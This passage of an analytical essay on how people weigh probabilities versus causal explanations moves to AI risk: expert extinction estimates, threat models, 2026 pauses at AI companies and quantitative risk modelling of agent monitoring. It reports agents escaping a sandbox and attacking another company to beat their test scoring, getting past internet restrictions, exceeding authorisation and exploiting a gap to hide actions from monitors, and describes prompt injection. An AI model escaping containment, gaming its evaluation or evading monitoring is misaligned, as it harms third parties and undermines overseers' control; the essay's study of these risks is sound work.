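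| Cause of death | Estimate for the whole category | Sum of estimates for its parts | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

The category of natural causes was split into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Splitting either category raised its total, which made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes much less so. More detail therefore helps people who have underestimated a risk but makes overestimates worse. Almost any detailed account of a booster failure, even a wrong one, would have improved NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

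The conjunction fallacy is less common when people estimate counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, about 25% did so.

### The branches nobody missed

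In a 1978 paper on fault trees, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied what people overlook. They drew a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. If they had noticed the omissions, they would have counted all the failures from those branches under "all other problems".

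| Participants | "All other problems" on the full tree | Correct share on the shortened tree | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first set of branches missing | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students, second set missing | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Experienced mechanics | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The "correct" shares come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree. In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but the students added only six to the last category. The mechanics, who repaired these machines for a living, added about 16 of their missing 38 points, which was more than the students but still less than half.

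Some of this may come from how people classify causes. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people partly redefine the remaining branches to include the missing causes, so that a fault in the starter might count as a battery problem. Misclassifying a fault is less serious than forgetting it, but someone would still check the wrong part.

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that adding detail to a branch had little effect, but splitting it into two branches made people think it more important. So vivid detail alone may matter less than whether a danger is listed separately. Either way, people assign the listed dangers some of the probability that belongs to those left off.

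The resulting total may still look reasonable. Suppose that pumps at the chemical works fail at 2% a year, and that seized bearings account for 0.5 percentage points of that. After hearing about the bearing on pump 14, the manager puts bearing failures at 1.5% a year and everything else at 0.3%. His total of 1.8% is nearly right, but he now expects too much from preventing bearing failures. If he fits alarms that prevent 80% of them, he will think the risk has fallen to 0.6%, when it has fallen from 2% to 1.6%.

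Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues trained volunteers for a forecasting tournament that began in 2011 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. Some volunteers learned to build scenarios, and others learned to reason about probability, including how to choose a reference class. In the first year, those trained in probability forecast world events more accurately than those trained in scenarios. The probability training also covered other techniques, such as averaging several estimates, so the use of reference classes may explain only part of the difference.

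### Childbed fever and lung cancer

Two episodes in medicine seem to support opposite answers to whether people need a mechanism before they will act on statistics. The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. In the clinic where doctors and medical students worked, 1,989 of 20,042 mothers (9.9%) died between 1841 and 1846, compared with 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) in the clinic where midwives trained. Most of the difference came from childbed fever, an infection. At the midwives' rate, about 1,200 fewer women would have died in the doctors' clinic.

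Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in that clinic, suspected that doctors were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 only 45 of the clinic's 3,556 mothers died, or 1.3%, about the same rate as in the midwives' clinic. Many leading obstetricians still rejected his theory when he died in 1865.

Semmelweis proposed a mechanism, in which "cadaverous particles" entered the women's blood, although people often tell the story as if his statistics failed because he had none. His explanation was incomplete because nobody yet knew about the bacteria involved, and his critics attacked it. Carl Levy, a Danish obstetrician, thought it improbable that the tiny amount of matter left under a student's fingernails could kill a patient. Semmelweis also waited until 1861 to publish a full account, and accepting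 it meant his colleagues had to admit that they had killed many of their own patients.

The case against smoking relied more on counts. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men, and that the average smoker's risk was nine or ten times a non-smoker's. The committee knew that tobacco smoke contained chemicals that cause cancer in animals, but nobody had worked out how these chemicals turned a healthy lung cell into a tumour. Researchers traced an important step only in 1996, when they showed that one of them damages a protective gene at the same points where lung tumours often have mutations.

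The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered him in 1959 without any new biology. If smoking were harmless, and smokers had nine times the rate of lung cancer only because more of them carried the gene, then the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 20% of non-smokers carried it, at least 180% of smokers would have to, which is impossible. The gene would therefore have to be rare among non-smokers and very closely tied to smoking, and nobody had found such a gene.

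The smoking researchers had other advantages over Semmelweis. By 1964 they had studies from several countries, 29 that looked back at patients' habits and seven that followed people over time, while his figures came mostly from one hospital. Doctors had become used to statistical arguments. The committee had official authority and a duty to reach a conclusion, and it could blame a product instead of its own profession.

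The difference in how long the two findings took to be accepted is smaller than it looks. The Surgeon General's committee reported on smoking 14 years after Doll and Hill's first paper. Semmelweis died 18 years after he introduced handwashing, and Joseph Lister published his work on antiseptic surgery two years later. Acceptance is also different from action. Semmelweis could immediately order his students to wash their hands, but about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25% still did in 1990.

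We can't tell from these two cases how much a better explanation of the mechanism would have helped Semmelweis, because the cases differ in so many ways. But the smoking case shows that officials can accept a cause before anyone understands the biology in detail, if the statistics are strong enough to rule out the main alternatives.

### An experiment with equal probabilities

To find out whether a mechanism by itself changes decisions, researchers would need to test people who make these decisions for a living, such as plant managers and safety engineers. Each would receive a warning that a machine has a 2% chance of failing this month, then decide whether to pay for a shutdown from a budget that affects their bonus.

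The researchers would test eight versions of the warning, varying three features separately. The warning would either explain how the machine could fail or give only the failure rate. It would be vivid, perhaps with a photograph of blackened grease, or plain. It would either offer a repair that lowers the risk or leave shutting down as the only option. Because mechanisms usually suggest repairs, separating the two would require telling some participants about a fault that nobody can reach, and others about a precaution that works whatever the cause, such as a spare machine.

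Keeping the probability equal is the hardest part, because people normally learn something about the risk from a mechanism. The researchers could explain that the 2% already takes the fault into account, then ask participants for their own estimates to see whether they believed it. If more people still chose to shut down when given an explanation, even with the same estimate and the same repair, they would be giving the explanation more weight than its effect on the risk justified. If only the repair affected their decisions, their preference would be sensible. Repeating the experiment under different burdens of proof would show how much the preference depends on the organisation's rules.

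The researchers could test accuracy with past cases with known outcomes, including some in which a convincing mechanism had turned out to be wrong. They would then compare participants' estimates with how often the machines failed.

A study would need roughly 780 participants to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Allen and Preiss found, about 10 percentage points. Testing whether a mechanism's effect is 10 points larger when a repair is available would take about four times as many participants, and that many safety engineers would be hard to recruit.

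Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Wells kept the probabilities similar and included experienced judges, but he asked about liability and nobody's money was at risk. Baesler and Burgoon varied vividness separately, but they compared statistics with stories. Tobin and Weary separated explanations from statistics in a message against legal gambling, and also varied the strength of the arguments. When the message contradicted people's views, strong explanations persuaded them more than weak ones if they doubted their understanding of causes but thought such understanding important. This suggests that a mechanism's effect depends partly on who hears it, but they measured attitudes to gambling, not decisions about a risk of known size.

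## How probability estimates, causal accounts and incidents have been received in AI

Decisions at AI companies in 2026 provide a rougher test than such an experiment would. Within a few months, managers heard several kinds of warning about the same technology and made some costly decisions. OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, paused some of its training, restricted work on one model and shelved another. The timing of these decisions gives some idea of which warnings mattered, although nobody controlled for other factors.

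### Four kinds of warning

An expert probability is an expert's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A threat model describes how an AI system, or someone using it, could cause a particular harm. A measured rate is the share of test runs in which a model does something it should not. An incident is a harmful event or near miss that has already happened.

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so an expert's 10% chance of one is a degree of belief, like the engineer's 70% for the bearing on pump 14, rather than a statistical prediction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers counting the deaths AI has caused so far and concludes that there are too few to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe today's AI, while the warnings are about future systems.

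Threat models describe mechanisms, often without giving a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a causal argument instead of a percentage. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) gives the argument's main steps: AI won't stop improving at the human level, the goals developers specify in training won't remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and engineers can't inspect a trained system's plans. He concludes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. A reader who doubts one of these steps can't tell from the argument how much to lower their estimate of the risk.

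A measured failure rate is an ordinary statistic. If a model deletes protected files in 30 of 1,000 test runs, the rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 4%. The developer can act on that figure without knowing why the model deletes the files. But the rate will hold in real use only if the tests resemble real use, which is the reference class problem again.

### Why the mechanism is often missing

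Engineers could trace a leaking booster joint to a stiff O-ring because they had designed each part for a purpose. Developers don't design the parts of a neural network this way. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and then have to work out what it has learned.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding the parts responsible for it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes why this is difficult. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it has no single function to identify. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months on a model with 70 billion weights and found a group of neurons that seemed to handle a particular task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons explained the model's performance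 less well, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

The commentary also argues that a useful explanation may be impossible to write down. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. An explanation that short would leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

This is a one-sided account by someone who works on a rival approach, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was much more hopeful about interpretability when the account was published. It also sets a high standard for explanation. The technician at the chemical works explained a seized bearing without describing every molecule of metal, and investigators can sometimes explain an AI system's behaviour by identifying its goal. But a developer who knows only the measured rate of a behaviour often can't tell whether a fix has removed the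 cause or just made the behaviour rarer in tests.

### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%, because some gave very high figures. The median in 2023 was 5%.

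AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10% or more. That is about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. Those who did not answer may hold similar views, but people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to compile its list.

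The wording of a question can also change the answers a great deal. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Nobody knows how much similar rewording would change the extinction estimate.

Other groups have given very different estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describe a months-long forecasting tournament from 2022. Participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public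 Event* (2026) gives the views of a Harvard audience.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
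| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 40–60% |

These estimates vary partly because they are for different outcomes. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk. But the experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question, and their medians still differed eightfold. Estimates also depend on assumptions about AI progress. In the 2026 estimates, the experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

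Individual researchers' estimates also can't be compared directly, because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares this with two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated about 50%, but the cited statement gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

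People who accept that a risk is substantial can still disagree about policy. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% preferred a slower pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted after the events of 2026, but different questions or samples could also explain the difference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

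### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough. The extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution are little help in estimating how likely people are to lose control of a superhuman AI.

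A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids by counting thousands of small impacts, using physics to extrapolate to larger ones, and calculating how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and government, so forecasters are left with personal judgement. Those in the tournament mostly supported theirs with speculation that anyone might offer.

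A forecaster can have a good track record and still exaggerate tiny risks, because the exaggeration is hard to detect from ordinary forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better on a standard measure.

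That number is so large partly because their forecasters judge different events, of all kinds. A rough calculation suggests that about 1,000 events would be enough if both forecasters judged the same ones and the true probabilities were spread evenly between zero and 1%. People can therefore be tested on rare events, but it is harder to find 1,000 that are similar enough to an AI catastrophe to show who would be good at predicting one.

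Small errors in these probabilities matter because the possible harm is so large. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will adopt drastic policies based on a number that no method supports. They also think a government that restricts people's freedom must give them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and they don't consider a forecaster's hunch sufficient.

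This objection resembles the one against convicting someone on statistics alone, and both are weaker when the decision is about a precaution. Some precautions, such as reporting AI incidents, also restrict people much less than a ban on development would. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that calling a risk "negligible" is already an estimate, only a vaguer one, and that numbers let people see where they disagree. In the reply's example, one person puts the extinction risk at one in a million and another at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. The second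 already expects such an attack, so it would hardly change their estimate.

The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack followed by a one in 1,000 chance of extinction already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. The mistake in the example supports the author's point, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

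Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside why they might underestimate it. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar criticism of their later work, which calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero. The article compares this with the first months of COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups, one that extrapolated the virus's exponential growth and another that relied on how rarely the world changes very quickly. The growth model rested on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread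 outside China as it had in Wuhan, but it proved more accurate. In this case, people gave a base rate too much weight relative to a mechanism.

One successful warning doesn't show how often such warnings succeed, and the article concedes that critics could name scares that came to nothing. Its better argument is that deep uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if safety were certain. NASA's managers made that mistake when doubts about the rocket counts led them to estimate the risk at 1 in 100,000.

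A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who is worried about extinction from AI, partly sides with Narayanan and Kapoor. Science, like a court, excludes some good evidence so that people with different starting beliefs can agree on the rest. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach a consensus. The writer fears that governments would make worse decisions if they relaxed these standards of evidence, but also that AI is changing too quickly for the usual process to keep up.

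Another practical weakness is that governments need to know what a proposed policy would achieve, and they can't learn this from the probability of catastrophe. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point, and added that it is unclear what people who estimate AI risk are assuming about efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% because they expect strict regulation. If a government then decided not to regulate because the risk was so low, the 1% estimate would no longer apply.

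### When language models agree on 10%

Readers may find a number more convincing when many sources give it. In November 2026, Kauk put the extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey to 241 language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The models' median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in the original survey.

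Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgements, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including articles about expert estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so if their errors were independent, the standard error of the mean would be only 4.6 / √241, or about 0.3 points.

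Adding more models' answers to an average improves it much less when the models share errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models is about as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 241 / 121, or about two independent estimates.

Some patterns in the answers are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The higher estimates could come from better reasoning about the danger, but they could also come from learning more of what worried researchers write. Half the models came out before 5 March 2026, so their training data could not have included the 10% median that AI Impacts published in September.

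Human experts influence each other too. In September 2026, shortly after Hubinger gave his estimate, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Hinton has thought about AI for decades, but his agreement with a figure already in the news is weaker evidence than an estimate he had reached without hearing it. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2024 that later forecasters could anchor on published medians, making estimates more similar without making them more accurate.

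### What preceded the decisions of 2026

Before 2026, leaders of AI companies gave alarming estimates of the risk from AI and continued to develop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

He may have continued because he thought other companies would build the same systems less carefully if Anthropic stopped, so continuing doesn't prove that he ignored his own estimate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. He was one of 12 current and former AI company employees interviewed for a series that Smartmania describes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník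 velkých AI laboratoří*. The organisers acknowledge that the group isn't representative, since they approached people through their own contacts.

Threat models had not persuaded many people either. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, people who predicted an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Their fears entered public debate that summer, after incidents at AI companies.

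The most important incident was in July. Smartmania reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from an isolated environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could beat it.

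About 58% of the agents joined, but this is a poor estimate of how often a single agent would attack a company, because the agents were in contact with each other and their decisions were not independent. The 1,200 agents are only one case for judging whether a group of agents would do this.

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models. Two news agencies linked the September pause to earlier incidents. The Press Trust of India cited an agent that had got past internet restrictions during training, and the Associated Press cited agents that had probed US government websites in the summer.

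Other decisions followed tests or doubts about what a model could do. In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level of cyber capability under OpenAI's safety rules. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. In September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it didn't reliably stay within its authorisation in internal tests.

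These two decisions count against the idea that companies act only after an incident. But both came after the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made OpenAI more willing to act on uncertain evidence. Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model is better evidence because it came before the attack. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June, some took that decision as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. On 12 June, also before the attack, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

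OpenAI's decision about Astra also reversed the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers had faced. OpenAI restricted the work because it could not show that Astra was below the critical level, rather than waiting for proof of danger. The precaution was temporary, since OpenAI began releasing Astra in September.

### Why an incident might move a company

An incident can satisfy even a manager who wants proof of danger, because it shows that the first steps of a threat model can happen. It also gives engineers something specific to fix, which an estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction does not. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI knew that its isolation had failed and that agents would attack a company to improve their scores.

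The incident gave an engineer who had thought such an escape almost impossible good reason to become much more worried, but gave one who had expected it little reason to revise their estimate. The second engineer might still have found it easier to persuade colleagues to pause afterwards, so a change in behaviour after an incident doesn't always mean that people had misjudged the risk.

Companies may also act for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Breaking into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits and criminal investigations, so a company has good reason to prevent a repeat even if nobody there fears extinction. The possibility of new laws may have been another reason to act. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes policymakers in Washington and California racing to impose new rules on AI that September.

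A company may also want to protect its reputation. The attack became public, and outsiders reported on how it had happened, so fear of lawsuits and bad publicity explains a response to the attack better than the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But a company that released a model after seeing it fail the company's own tests would have trouble defending itself if the model later caused harm.

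Competition can make a company more or less willing to pause. A company loses less by pausing if its rivals pause too, which may be one reason Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down on 12 September and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Irving thought this was not enough, arguing that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. Competition may also have made it easier for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because it already had a new model on the market.

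The timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Amodei made his call after the summer's incidents and just days after Hubinger gave his estimate and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Internal records could help if they showed what managers had proposed before each event and which argument changed the decision.

Research on how people respond to AI warnings also doesn't settle whether probabilities or causal explanations are more persuasive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured opinions before and after one event and did not compare a probability with a mechanism. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds. They used numbers and causal explanations together, so the result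 doesn't show which works better, but it suggests that people who already have firm views on AI may resist both.

### Whether AI companies are normalising deviance

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance to AI companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that these companies increasingly trust the output of language models, although the models don't reliably follow instructions. The companies let AI agents take actions with real consequences, usually without trouble, and over time they become less careful or stop having a person check the work because "it worked last time".

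Rehberger is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Even 1,000 tasks without a successful attack are weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper bound on the rate of successful attacks is still about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would have about 3,000 successful attacks a day. The bound also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, but attackers can look for methods that nobody has tried.

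The comparison with the shuttle is imperfect. NASA's engineers had a design that allowed no O-ring erosion, so they could have seen how far they had departed from it. Language models have no comparable specification, and developers expect some errors. If a model becomes more reliable, checking its work less often may be sensible. Willison noted in December 2025 that there had been no widely reported cases of prompt injection causing real economic harm, which may mean that existing precautions were working or that companies had been lucky.

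OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are partly evidence against Rehberger's view. A company that had fully normalised such behaviour would have found a reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra despite its failed tests. But NASA also stopped to fix individual causes of O-ring damage while it gradually accepted more damage overall, so a few pauses don't rule out the same drift. A better test would be to compare the limits that companies set before testing a model with the results they later accepted. Rehberger's argument would be much stronger if companies repeatedly raised those limits after a model exceeded them, without new evidence that the higher limits were safe.

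## How to combine both kinds of evidence in a warning about AI

A company that sets a safety limit in advance needs risk estimates it can compare with that limit. It also needs numbers to judge whether the danger described in a threat model justifies a precaution. But a probability of extinction alone doesn't show which system to change, so some researchers are adapting probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI so that each number belongs to a step in a causal account. Others are developing safety cases, in which the developer must argue that a system is safe enough to use.

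### Building an estimate from a scenario

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that they have tried mainly on cyberattacks by people who use language models. They begin by choosing scenarios. In their example, the possible attackers, targets and methods of attack make 560 combinations. They keep a small number that are realistic, that have happened often, or that AI would change the most. They then break each scenario into four factors:

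expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If ten groups each attempt 20 cyberattacks a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and causing $3 million of damage, the expected damage is $6 million a year. The chance of success depends on a series of steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there.

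The analysts first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying heavily on base rates and incident reports. To estimate how much AI adds, they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experts have to convert the benchmark scores into probabilities of harm. For example, the analysts might ask how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if its language model could reliably solve a particular coding task but nothing harder. The experts answer for tasks at about five levels of difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. They then discuss and revise their answers.

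A computer then draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the total and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of results instead of a single figure. Analysts can also vary one factor at a time to see which affects the total most and would therefore be the most useful to measure better.

Experts may need up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. To save time, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Its answers closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts, but this agreement doesn't show that the model or the group was right.

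### What the modellers have not solved

Nobody can yet check these totals against what happens. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that analysts want to predict have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and other difficulties.

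Analysts can check parts of a model. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, after replacing three of them with false figures and reasons. He objected to all three. This suggests that a careful reviewer can catch large errors, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that the other nine figures were right. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing individual steps with results from randomised trials, such as those that measure how much a language model helps novice hackers.

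Another problem is that attackers may succeed in ways the analysts have not listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this but set the probability of unlisted paths to zero to keep their first version simple. Participants in the workshop thought many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds, which can show that a danger is worth fixing but not that a system is safe.

The steps may also depend on each other. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Five factors form ten pairs that could be related in this way, and ten factors form 45, so most analysts assume the factors are independent. Murray and colleagues make each step conditional on the success of earlier ones, but they don't allow for a probable rise in the number of people attempting attacks if attacks became easier. They also expect to understate the total risk if a few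 extreme attacks cause much of the damage.

A more detailed model would help analysts see where to intervene, but it would also require more numbers that nobody has measured. Some workshop participants feared that very detailed models would look more accurate than they are. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models with different assumptions. Even if the models disagree about the yearly damage, a manager can use them to choose a precaution as long as they agree on which one would help most.

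### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company uses an AI agent for 100,000 tasks a year, and the agent sometimes exceeds its authority, for example by deleting files it only has permission to read. An automated monitor catches most of these actions in time for staff to reverse them.

| Step | Rate | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out a task | | 100,000 |
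| It does something outside its authority | 0.1% of tasks | 100 |
| Nobody notices | 5% of those actions | 5 |
| The unnoticed action causes serious harm | 2% of those | 0.1 |

If these harmful events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If they instead come in groups of ten, perhaps because agents act together as they did against Hugging Face, the same average means about a 1% chance per year of ten at once.

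The 2% has to be the share of *unnoticed* actions that cause serious harm. Suppose the company had instead found that 2% of all unauthorised actions were seriously harmful, and that the monitor missed 15% of the harmful ones because they were unusual. The expected number would then be 100 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.3, and the yearly chance would be 26%.

If each of the three rates could be three times too high or three times too low, the expected number of harmful events could be anywhere from 0.1 / 27 to 0.1 × 27, and the yearly chance from 0.4% to 93%. Those extremes occur only if all three rates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each factor of three represents a 95% range, the 95% range for the yearly chance is roughly 1.5% to 49%. The company can use this narrower range only if nothing is likely to distort all three rates together, as tests that are much easier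 than real work could.

Because the three rates are equally uncertain, learning any one of them exactly would narrow the widest range by the same amount, to between 1% and 59%. The company should therefore start with the one that is easiest to measure. The table shows how much evidence it would need to observe about ten cases of each kind:

| Rate | How to measure it | Evidence needed for ten cases |
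|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the agent's authority (0.1%) | Check a random sample of ordinary tasks | 10,000 tasks |
| Actions that nobody notices (5%) | Plant unauthorised actions and count how many the monitor misses | 200 planted actions |
| Unnoticed actions that cause serious harm (2%) | Follow up the consequences of unnoticed actions | 500 unnoticed actions, or 100 years of operation |

The monitor's miss rate is the most useful rate to measure. If the monitor missed 50 of 1,000 planted actions, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3.7% to 6.5%. The test would also show which kinds of action the monitor misses. Halving the miss rate would halve the expected harm from unauthorised actions. The rate of serious harm is much harder to measure, so the company would probably have to rely on simulations and expert judgement.

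Planted actions may be easier to catch than real ones, particularly if an agent is trying to avoid detection. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A test with ordinary planted actions might not reveal a weakness like this, so some testers should try to get past the monitor.

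The calculation also leaves out some kinds of harm, such as the agent paying a convincing fake invoice without exceeding its authority. The company could use incident records to allow for these. If a quarter of serious incidents with similar software had happened in ways that nobody had listed, the expected number would rise from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.75, or 0.133, and the yearly chance would rise to about 12%.

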